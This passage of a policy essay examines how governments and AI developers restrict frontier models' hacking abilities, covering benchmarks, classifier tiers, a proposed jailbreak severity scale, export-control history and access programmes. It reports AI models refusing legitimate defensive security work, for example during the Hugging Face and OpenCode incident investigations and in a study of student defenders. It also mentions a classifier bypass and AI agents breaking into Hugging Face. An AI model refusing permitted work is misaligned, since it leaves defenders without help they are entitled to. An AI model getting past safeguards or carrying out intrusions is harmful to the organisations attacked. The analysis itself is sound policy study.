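Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a benchmark called CyberGym in 2025 that closely follows the maintainer's procedure. A model gets the code of a real program and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The input succeeds if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. A high score shows that a model can write a working trigger for a flaw and also the check a maintainer needs before shipping the repair, so changing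 the pass mark cannot separate the two skills.

Overbreadth recurs in legislation for the same reason. Rep. Moran's separate bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, lists capabilities that could help offensive operations through the "discovery, exploitation, chaining, weaponization, or operationalization of vulnerabilities". Defenders also start by discovering vulnerabilities. Under the bill, the capability must reach a "scale, speed, or level of sophistication" that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. This requirement excludes weak models, but defenders want scale and speed too.

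Trump's order treats the same skill as both offensive and defensive. Besides the secret benchmark, it provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for vulnerabilities, a search for grant money for "advanced AI vulnerability detection", and help in getting covered frontier models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These aims are compatible, since the government may reasonably want hospitals to have a model before criminals do. But the label "covered frontier model" only identifies a powerful tool, and somebody still has to decide who may use it and for what.

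Anthropic faced this problem when it wrote rules for Fable 5's classifiers. Those rules are the most detailed public attempt to sort cyber tasks by risk, and they use four categories. Prohibited tasks include writing ransomware and sabotaging a power station. "High-risk dual use" tasks, which Fable 5 also blocks for now, include penetration testing and writing exploits. "Low-risk dual use" tasks include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin. Benign tasks include debugging, installing patches and taking malware apart to study it.

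For the high-risk group, Anthropic concedes that only context separates legitimate uses from harmful ones: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The prohibited list also includes evading security software and copying data out of a network, which Anthropic says defenders do regularly. These two activities are close to the two conditions of the 2013 definition. Anthropic's list is far more specific, and the company can correct it in a day, but it still affects some of the same people as the 2013 definition.

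### How the new terms could drift

Officials could read an existing term more broadly, as BIS did with "technology" for developing intrusion software. The NSA director can do this without anyone outside noticing, because both the benchmark and the threshold are secret. Public terms can also be read more broadly. After the Fable 5 bypass, Sacks spoke of a "cyber weapon" where Anthropic and Moussouris saw ordinary defensive work. If a law covers help with a "cyber weapon", as FRONTIER's July text does, that disagreement becomes a legal one. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June used "offensive cyber weapon", but adding "offensive" would not have settled the disagreement, which was about whether the behaviour was offensive.

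A term can also keep its meaning but be used for a new purpose. In 2023, President Biden used a threshold of 10^26 calculations to decide which developers had to report to the government. A later export rule, now rescinded, used the same threshold to decide whose model weights needed a licence, and it now also appears in California's law and in FRONTIER. Even if the threshold was a reasonable guess about who should report, it isn't necessarily a good way to decide who needs a licence.

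The same could happen to "covered frontier model". The label now leads only to a voluntary review, but Wilson Sonsini considers any model that receives it a strong candidate for export controls. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expect that developers who stay out of the review may find it harder to win government contracts. A company that would happily accept the label for a 30-day review might contest it if it meant losing its foreign customers, and would have to do so without seeing the test for the label.

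The third form of drift needs no decision by anyone. A fixed threshold gradually comes to cover ordinary models because the field has advanced past it. Cybench, a benchmark that researchers at Stanford published in August 2024, consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests. The best model in their main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5 per cent of them. In *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Anthropic reported results for later models with ten attempts at each task:

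| Model | Release | Cybench tasks solved, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 35.9 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 76.5 per cent |

Suppose that Congress had passed a law in February 2025 requiring a licence for any model that solved half of these tasks in ten attempts. The threshold would have looked cautious, because Anthropic's new model fell well below it. Seven months later, with no change in its wording or interpretation, the law would have covered the company's mid-priced model, which programmers used every day for work unrelated to security. By December 2026 it would probably apply to most good coding assistants, and officials would have to choose between enforcing it against everyone and ignoring it.

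Requiring a licence for one model achieves little if the customer can get the same help from twenty others. A dangerous skill stays dangerous however many models have it, which is a reason to keep repairing software.

Compute thresholds can also come to miss models with dangerous skills, because developers keep learning to get the same ability out of less training. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched Fable 5's exploit demonstration, an example of how far such skills had already spread.

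### Is capability easier to measure than intent?

The best reply to these arguments is that 2015 is a misleading precedent, because the negotiators tried to define something that nobody could observe. As Bratus objected, a "standard execution path" depends on the programmers' intentions. Testers can, however, observe a model's hacking ability by having it attack a simulated company network, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, and seeing how far it gets.

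The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) suggests why legislators should prefer such tests to the old approach. The bill covered models above 10^26 calculations if they were "designed to produce outputs" relating to cyber capabilities, among other subjects, as well as any broadly capable, general-purpose model of that size. Nobody designs Claude or GPT specifically for break-ins, so the first criterion alone would miss them. The second covers them whether or not they can hack, which an experiment would at least test.

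The reply is largely correct. When British and American officials disagreed in 2015 about what the definition covered, no observation could have shown which side was right. If two laboratories disagree about whether a model can take over a test network, they can compare their methods and run the test again.

Benchmarks measure a model together with a particular setup, including how much the tester spends. On CyberGym, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9 per cent of the known flaws when Anthropic limited spending to $2 per task, and 66.7 per cent when it gave the model 30 tries, which cost about $45 per task. Under a legal threshold of 50 per cent, the same model would have been classified as safe or dangerous depending on the budget. The higher figure is surely more relevant to security, because an attacker who wants to get into a bank will spend $45. But an intelligence agency would spend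 far more, and it isn't obvious where a tester should stop.

Tools raise the same difficulty. A model that can run programs, inspect their memory and hand subtasks to copies of itself will usually get further than one that can only write text. People keep building better tools after a model's release, so a test result from launch day may understate what the same model can do a year later. A rule could specify the tools and the budget so that anyone could repeat the test, but it would be precise only about those test conditions, and attackers would not be limited to them.

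Test results also depend on whether safeguards are included. Without classifiers, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should get nearly the same result, because they share one model. If the products were tested as customers receive them, Mythos 5 would rate far higher, at least until somebody got past Fable 5's classifiers. If officials worry about thieves stealing the weights, they should test the model without classifiers, because a thief can run it that way. If they worry about the public, they should test the product and have skilled people try to break its safeguards. Trump's order refers only to the "capabilities of AI models", which doesn't settle which test the NSA should run.

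Experiments of this kind also cannot measure authorisation, because a model breaks into the test network in the same way whether or not the imaginary owner has hired it. Good benchmarks would give governments a much better definition of capability than the negotiators of 2013 had of intrusion software, but whether that capability is "offensive" would still depend on the user.

### A severity scale that moves with the field

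Anthropic's proposal for rating jailbreaks avoids a fixed threshold by comparing a model with what attackers already have. The company published an early draft when Fable 5 returned and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modelled the proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate software flaws.

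The scale has four parts. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and it scores highest when the output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds an expert up. *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same jailbreak works. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the jailbreak. A public jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

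Assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a level from 0 (for information only) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and the finding stays at level 0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. Assessors may raise a level by judgement but may not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak had exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if nobody could fix it soon.

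Anthropic illustrates the capability score with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If somebody gets a present-day model to do the same thing, the score is zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw. A Cybench threshold from February 2025 does not adjust for what other tools can do.

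Anthropic takes the same approach to what Fable 5 will do. It wants to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and to allow the rest. This is at least a workable answer to the problem that attackers and defenders need the same skill, because blocking a search that anyone can run elsewhere hinders defenders more than attackers, who are barely affected.

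The comparison can understate the combined risk when several developers advance together. If five companies release models that can all find the same dangerous flaws, each can point to the other four and claim that its own model adds little. Every claim would be true, even though attackers would be better off than they were a year earlier. A low score means only that blocking this one model would not help much, and the capability may still be harmful.

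The draft also gives more weight to helping experts than to helping beginners. That makes sense if the main fear is a new kind of attack that only the best hackers could otherwise manage. But the European code treats lower barriers for unskilled attackers as part of the risk. Anthropic might give a modest capability-gain score to a jailbreak that let thousands of amateurs run well-known attacks, while a regulator in Brussels might still be very worried about it.

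The scale would not have settled the June dispute either. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique produced nothing that other models could not, so its capability gain was zero and the finding belonged at level 0. An official who suspected that the same technique would yield more would have scored it higher, and could have cited Moussouris's view that it had no good fix. But the scale would have narrowed the argument to what an attacker could get from Fable 5 that was unavailable elsewhere, which testers can investigate. To answer that, someone has to keep testing the other models, including the Chinese ones, and in June the only published comparison came from Anthropic.

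## Do restrictions on AI models hurt defenders more than attackers?

Critics of the June order judged it by what attackers could get elsewhere, much as Anthropic does when it rates a jailbreak on its scale. A restriction takes a tool away from defenders, who obey the law and their suppliers' terms of use, but only inconveniences attackers, who can switch to an unrestricted model. Moussouris argued this about the export controls, as did the signatories of the open letter.

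There is good evidence that restrictions hinder defenders. The evidence that attackers switch easily is more mixed, and the argument that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers leaves out what defenders might achieve with a model that attackers don't have yet.

The argument applies to developers' own safeguards as well as to government orders, and the two are hard to separate. Platformer reported that the Trump administration made companies limit their models' cyber capabilities as a condition of release. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that every American developer now had a reason to block too much, because none wanted to be the next target of special export controls.

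### Refusals in the middle of an attack

Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July, published the most detailed account of a refusal during an attack. Its security team had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and wanted an AI model to reconstruct what had happened. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identified those models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

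Defenders can switch models too, which the simple version of the argument leaves out. But switching was easier for Hugging Face than it would be for most companies, because hosting open models is its business. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) wrote that the switch delayed the response and that most organisations lack the expertise to switch at short notice.

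The switch also depended on a Chinese model being legal to use. The administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, according to an article on Telkom University's website (2026). Such a ban would create the asymmetry critics describe, because a law-abiding American company would lose its fallback while criminals kept theirs.

Hugging Face profits from open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has long opposed restrictions on them. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a team can't have its tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an incident. The company's report was more careful and said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised having a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. David Sacks, who had defended the June order, complained that the safeguards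 "actually impaired defensive security".

Something similar happened to OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, in October. Attackers hit its systems continuously for 48 hours and obtained some customers' access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services. The Korean broadcaster SBS, in *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, relayed an Axios report on what followed. Leading models helped with the investigation at first, but began refusing when it reached code that might be malicious. OpenCode got past the refusals by joining Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders a less restricted model.

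These are two cases, both at AI companies whose staff post a lot online, so they don't show how common the problem is. But the problem should be easier to measure than the research that people quietly dropped after 2013, because a refused request leaves a log entry. Bianco advises security teams to track how often models refuse their requests.

### How often models refuse legitimate work

Every year, student teams in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that the students made to AI models. The models refused 12.2 per cent of them.

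Refusal rates varied widely between tasks. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about hardening a system, which means changing its settings to make it harder to attack, and 34.3 per cent of requests about analysing malware. They refused no requests about reading logs. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" failed 30.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for the rest.

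The models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6 per cent of the others. Harder tasks might have explained the difference, so the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove the claims of permission. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent.

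Campbell and colleagues call this a failure to take authorisation into account. They are right, but there is some reason not to rely on claims of authorisation that a model can't check. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reported that attackers in recent break-ins had described their work to models as defensive.

The study's exact rates are out of date because the three models were from 2024. Newer models are much more capable, and their developers rely more on separate classifiers, which can block a request the model itself would have answered. The researchers also counted vague answers as refusals.

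More recent evidence suggests the blocking has become stricter. In June, independent organisations trying to evaluate Fable 5 found that its classifiers diverted some of their test questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened to every task on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". The company described this as deliberate and said it was still trying to reduce the errors that affect people writing secure code.

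### The cost of the new classifier

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic said its new classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. The company did not say how many extra harmless coding and debugging requests the classifier also blocked.

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. A programmer with a simple bug probably gets a slightly worse answer. Moussouris objected that coding and debugging are "the daily work of defense", so even a small loss of quality adds up. The fallback may also fail when a defender needs it most, since the models that refused Hugging Face's requests reportedly included a Claude Opus model.

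Much of this over-blocking is hard to avoid, because attackers send only a small share of all requests. As an invented example, suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests and 1 in 1,000 is malicious. A good filter might catch 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Requests blocked | 990 | 19,980 |
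| Requests allowed | 10 | 979,020 |

The filter blocks 20,970 requests, about 95 per cent of them benign. It would have to wrongly block only about 0.1 per cent of benign requests, instead of 2 per cent, for even half of the blocked requests to be malicious.

A filter for hacking is more likely to block legitimate security work by mistake than requests on unrelated subjects. Suppose it wrongly blocks 2 per cent of a million requests, and 40,000 of the million come from people doing security work. If nearly all the errors fell on them, the filter would block about half of their requests. The developer could then truthfully report a 2 per cent error rate while defenders found the model almost useless.

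The filter may still be worth using. It blocks about 20 benign requests for each malicious one, which may be acceptable if the malicious request would have helped somebody shut down a hospital. But blocking a request prevents harm only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. If nine out of ten attackers could, the filter would keep help from attackers in only 99 cases, and it would block about 200 benign requests for each of them.

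*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a better way to set such filters. A developer would estimate how much a request contributes to an attack and how risky that attack is, then weigh this against the benefit to defence and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing. Filters set this way would probably stop blocking a lot of malware analysis. They would make less difference to exploit writing, which scores high on both attack risk and defensive benefit.

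### What attackers can use instead

The best open-weight models were nearly as capable as the leading public American ones by the summer of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and Forlini cites a report that it matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The Chinese company Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 in July. By late August, Bianco thought open-weight models had closed most of the reasoning gap that had once made American models worth using despite their safeguards.

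Most of these comparisons concern general ability, and a model can write good software and still be poor at breaking into it. The flaws in Amazon's report are a more direct test. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, an older Chinese model, also found them, so an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 in June lost almost no ability to do that kind of work.

Restricting the most capable models denies attackers something more valuable, which is greater skill at exploiting known flaws. In June, OpenAI published results for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that it gave only to vetted defenders. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw, they scored 81.8 and 85.6 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). On ExploitGym, which requires turning a known flaw into a working break-in, they scored 25.95 and 39.5 per cent. The two versions were about equally good at triggering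 flaws, but the restricted one was clearly better at exploiting them.

Some experts doubt that any American model is far ahead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier called it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. That was too strong, given that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both of the British institute's simulated networks. In August, Schneier (2026) made a more careful point in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. He wrote that nothing in the Hugging Face break-in was exclusive to the leading laboratories' models, because much depends on the software that directs a model's work.

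James Lewis of the think tank CEPA argued that at least four other countries matched or nearly matched the United States in hacking. He wrote that China had recently announced two or three programmes that found vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos. A government's announcement about its own technology is weak evidence, but his wider point is sound. Foreign intelligence services have skilled staff and other tools, so a restriction on one American product hinders them less than it hinders other attackers. Yet Lutnick named military intelligence as the concern in his letter.

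Ordinary criminals can also find models without safeguards. ThreatDown, a security firm, counted 75 such models published on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. The counts show that these models are easy to find, but they don't measure quality, and many of the uploads may be poor or nearly identical.

Even so, reports of misuse show that attackers have often used the hosted models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, in August 2025 Anthropic described one criminal who used Claude to steal data and set ransom demands, and another with little technical skill who used it to build ransomware for sale. Later that year, the company disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a handful. The hackers could have used an open-weight model, with no account for Anthropic to close, but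 they chose Claude, presumably because it was better or easier to use.

These reports are biased because a developer can see misuse of its own models but not misuse of open models on private machines. The cases are also old for this field, and the substitutes have improved since. Bianco says that state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own computers after developers banned them. Still, the reports are evidence against the idea that attackers lose nothing from restrictions. Safeguards on hosted models probably hinder people like the ransomware seller most, who want a tool that works without much effort. They do little to stop a patient group that can run and adapt its own model.

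### The case for wide access

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe, who has long worked in computer security, argues that the whole debate rests on a mistake about what attackers lack. In his experience, penetration testers nearly always get into the companies that hire them, so he infers that real attackers don't need a better supply of unknown flaws. If they did, he says, AI tools would already have caused a visible surge in break-ins, and he saw none.

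Saxe expects defenders to gain more from AI models than attackers, because defenders have more work than they can do. He imagines a hundred AI agents for every human security engineer, finding and repairing bugs and correcting misconfigured systems. Somebody has to invent the products that would make this reliable, and he doubts that a few large companies will manage it alone, so he wants students, open-source volunteers and security staff at thousands of organisations to have the best models. He notes that people also feared Metasploit and fuzzing would help attackers, but wide access to those tools turned out to help defence.

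Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* offers some support for his first premise. It says attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities, so finding more would not automatically lead to more attacks. But it also says Mythos stands out less for finding flaws than for exploiting them without help, which used to take an expert a lot of time. The need for that expert time may be part of the reason attackers left the rest alone.

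The missing surge is weaker evidence than Saxe suggests. When he wrote, only selected organisations had lawful access to Mythos, and the public had been using Fable 5, with its strict safeguards, for just a few days. The lack of a surge could mean that attackers didn't need these models or that the restrictions were working. Saxe is more convincing about how much defenders have to gain. He also accepts that evidence could one day justify locking down a model, so he disagrees with Anthropic more about the current evidence than about the principle.

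### What a head start is worth

The best reply to the asymmetry argument is that attackers will get equivalent models, but even a short delay can help if defenders have the model in the meantime, because attackers can't exploit flaws that defenders have already repaired. Anthropic justified Project Glasswing this way. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview and said that nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to release one safely.

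The June order fails by this standard. It took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners for two weeks, which shortened the defenders' head start. Attackers lost only Fable 5 and could keep using GPT-5.5 or a Chinese model. Anthropic's tiered access does better because it keeps Mythos from most attackers and lets some defenders use it. But Just Security reported that at least one group had already gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

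A head start is useful only if people repair the flaws before it ends. Defenders have found a very large number of them, but repairs have been uneven.

| Where the figures come from | Flaws found | Known repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, testing Mythos Preview on one version of Firefox | 271 | 271 |
| Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, first five months | 26,153, mostly unchecked | 202 |
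| Glasswing partners, April to July, with Anthropic's checked open-source findings to October | About 135,000, checked | More than 9,300 patches |
| OpenAI's Codex Security, March to June | No total given | 70,000 marked as fixed by people |

Mozilla had the most impressive result, finding and fixing more than ten times as many flaws as it had with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Mozilla controls its own code, employs people to maintain it and can send an update to every user.

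Open-source projects often have none of these advantages. OpenAI cites research that found that in 94 per cent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 per cent of the code added in a year. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to such projects, and the projects had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Their requests were reasonable, since serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average and maintainers were already sorting through many poor AI-written reports.

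The 202 repairs in the table come from an audit of Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated that this was 0.8 per cent of all findings. That percentage makes the project look worse than it was, because most findings were still waiting for a human check and no maintainer had seen them. Maintainers had fixed about 7 per cent of the 2,736 findings that had reached the ledger. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two counts.

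The audit also shows that Claude overstated the severity of flaws. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Other people were evidently finding the same flaws, and an attacker could too, so the head start loses value each week a finding waits in the queue.

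The total of about 135,000 flaws is much larger because companies were mostly checking their own systems. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported that the partners' figures, including the count of 9,300 patches, came from only 33 organisations. Anthropic believes the true number of flaws is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. One patch can fix several flaws, so dividing patches by flaws would understate the share of flaws repaired. But partners clearly found flaws much faster than they shipped patches.

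Defenders did not always need exclusive access to a model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning tool, Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Codex Security worked at an even larger scale, though its figure of 70,000 findings includes every kind and relies on users' own labels. A company with a backlog of ordinary flaws may gain more from a decent model and some spare engineers than from the best model.

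Restricted models matter more for difficult flaws. In August, OpenAI reported that its newest restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had found two flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Used together, they broke through one of the browser's protections. Google fixed the problem (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). A flaw like this is worth finding before an attacker has a comparable model.

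The head-start argument is therefore sound, but the benefit so far has been smaller than one would expect from the totals. When Anthropic (2026) launched a longer-term programme for power grids, water systems and open-source software in October, it admitted that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Who was left out, and how access widened

The first Glasswing partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which already had some of the best security teams in the world. Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), justified the choice by the number of people who depend on these companies' software. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a small clinic benefits without doing anything. But Microsoft can't fix the clinic's old equipment or badly configured machines. Just Security pointed out that schools, hospitals and utilities had no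 access, and that European governments resented a private American company making decisions that affected their security.

Developers also gained unusual power over competition among security companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that these companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Now they also compete on access to models, and the AI companies help decide who gets it.

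Access widened quickly over the summer. By late June, OpenAI had agreed Trusted Access for Cyber partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions. It also let about 30 security companies build its models into their products, so that customers could benefit without needing access themselves. In August, it split its programme into Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for advanced research and authorised attacks. That month, Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to more defenders through partners' products and Claude Security. It also offered $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

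On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals. The merged programme has three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | A few days |
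| Red Team | Also authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Organisations only | A few weeks |
| Specialized | Also tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | A small group of organisations | Jointly with the US government |

Anthropic tested the access tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage attacks, five times each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the Defense tier, they blocked 46 at some point. At the Red Team tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68 per cent). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives practically the same rate, 67.6 per cent, for the model without safeguards.

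Anthropic checks the user's identity and purpose in advance, so the same request can get different answers from different people. This is a big improvement on using a classifier to infer who is typing. In the base-rate example, putting verified defenders in their own tier would spare them most of the wrong blocks without loosening the filter for anyone else.

A defender's access tier still matters, however. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, the same model under Daybreak Blue 2 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red 95 per cent. A defender with Blue access can investigate a break-in and analyse malware, but gets little help proving that a difficult flaw is exploitable. Anthropic doesn't admit individual researchers to its Red Team tier, although people working alone have found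 many important flaws.

Access tiers also don't help defenders who haven't applied for them. When the models refused to help OpenCode in mid-October, Daybreak Blue had existed for two months and Anthropic's Defense tier for more than a week. A review that takes a few days is fast compared with export licensing, but the attack on OpenCode lasted 48 hours. OpenCode's co-creator Dax Raad wrote afterwards that the company needed to be more proactive.

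## Where does the comparison with 2015 fail?

When AI models stopped helping OpenCode in October, the company could still tell anyone in the world what it knew about the attack. By contrast, under the draft rule of 2015, a security team could have kept using its tools at home but might have needed a licence to explain a new exploit to a colleague abroad.

The draft rule covered products built to break into computers and the knowledge behind those products. A frontier model does many other kinds of work, and its developer usually runs it as a service. These differences make control easier to justify than it was in 2015 in some ways and harder in others.

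### A model has no single purpose

In 2017, the Wassenaar members repaired their control partly by narrowing its software entry to products built to generate, command or deliver intrusion software. That wording relies on the phrase "specially designed". Roughly, software is specially designed for a use if its makers gave it particular features for that use, so a product that people happen to use that way usually doesn't qualify. Some countries apply the phrase more strictly than others.

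FinSpy easily qualifies, because nobody would buy it for any other purpose. Claude Fable 5 does not, because its skill at finding flaws is hard to separate from its skill at writing software. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that models' hacking skills had improved along with their general abilities. Developers once trained most models for one task, but general-purpose models increasingly beat specialised ones. The best coding models, for example, were either the most capable general models or derived from them.

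A regulator could look for purpose in how a developer trained the model. SIPRI, which studied how export controls apply to AI in military and security systems, suggests examining each stage of development. Basic learning algorithms reveal little because everyone uses them, but the choice and labelling of training data can show what the developer wanted the model to do. This may work for a model trained to recognise targets in drone footage, but it works less well for hacking, because practice at finding flaws also makes a model better at debugging. SIPRI accepts that export controls can't cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

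A rule limited to models built for hacking would also miss general-purpose models that can write exploits. It would probably cover OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber but not its GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI ran the test with the access it gives vetted defenders, so ordinary users would get less help from Astra.

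The 2017 wording is still useful for software that people build around a model. It would probably cover a console sold for directing AI agents to break into phones, whichever model the console used. Models' lack of a single purpose weakens the case for putting the models themselves on a control list. It matters less for rules about who may use a model and on whose computers, because those rules don't depend on why somebody built the model.

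### What else people lose

If BIS had refused a licence for CANVAS, the foreign subsidiary that wanted it would have lost a way to test its own defences, but its accountants and chemists would have been unaffected. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that a general-purpose model is different, because the same model can support scientific research, software development, cyber operations and military planning for millions of users. When a government cuts off access because of one of these uses, people lose the others too. In June even Americans lost access, because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality.

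The size of this loss depends on what people can use instead. Anthropic's older models stayed available during the shutdown, so a biologist who had been analysing data with Fable 5 could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. The biologist had to use a less capable model for eighteen days and lost whatever time it took to redo the work. Such losses were small for each person but considerable across many millions of users, though much less than losing AI altogether. A rule that covered every model above some level of skill would cause a larger loss, because it would remove the close substitutes as well.

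Some of the harm comes later, if customers stop trusting the supply. Like the five Democratic senators, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that the order might drive foreign customers away from American models, probably towards Chinese ones. The immediate evidence for this forecast is mixed. Several allied governments had joined OpenAI's programme for defenders by the end of June, so they evidently still wanted American models.

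But a model's many uses also increase the danger. Gamma and Hacking Team sold specialised products to governments, while a general-purpose model gives some hacking skill to hundreds of millions of people who bought it for other reasons. If developers did nothing to limit that skill, far more people would have it than ever had Gamma's FinSpy. The loss of harmless uses weakens the case for restricting a whole model, but not the case for limiting its hacking skill.

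### Researchers can still talk to each other

The entry on "technology" was the worst part of the 2015 draft for defenders, because it covered what researchers told one another. Limiting access to a hosted model doesn't restrict that communication. The researcher in Boston who found a flaw in a German controller could still explain it to the manufacturer and discuss it with a Chinese colleague, even if neither researcher could use Mythos 5.

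In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, for example, the model found two previously unknown software flaws and used them in an attack, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. If the government had shut Astra down the next day, OpenAI could still have explained both flaws to the maintainers.

Restricting a model can leave flaws unfixed, because defenders without it may find fewer of them or take longer to understand an attack. But they can try another tool or do the work by hand. The 2015 draft rule would have delayed repairs of flaws that somebody had already found and wanted to report, which is harder to justify. The case for control is therefore stronger for hosted models, because limiting access to one hinders defenders less than limiting what they can tell each other.

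The advantage depends on what officials count as an export. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) asked whether the export is the model's weights, the act of answering a request or the capability itself. Wassenaar's definition of "technology" includes technical data and technical assistance, and an AI model's explanation of an exploit looks a lot like either. If officials treated the answer itself as controlled, a researcher who emailed it to a colleague in Germany might be exporting it again.

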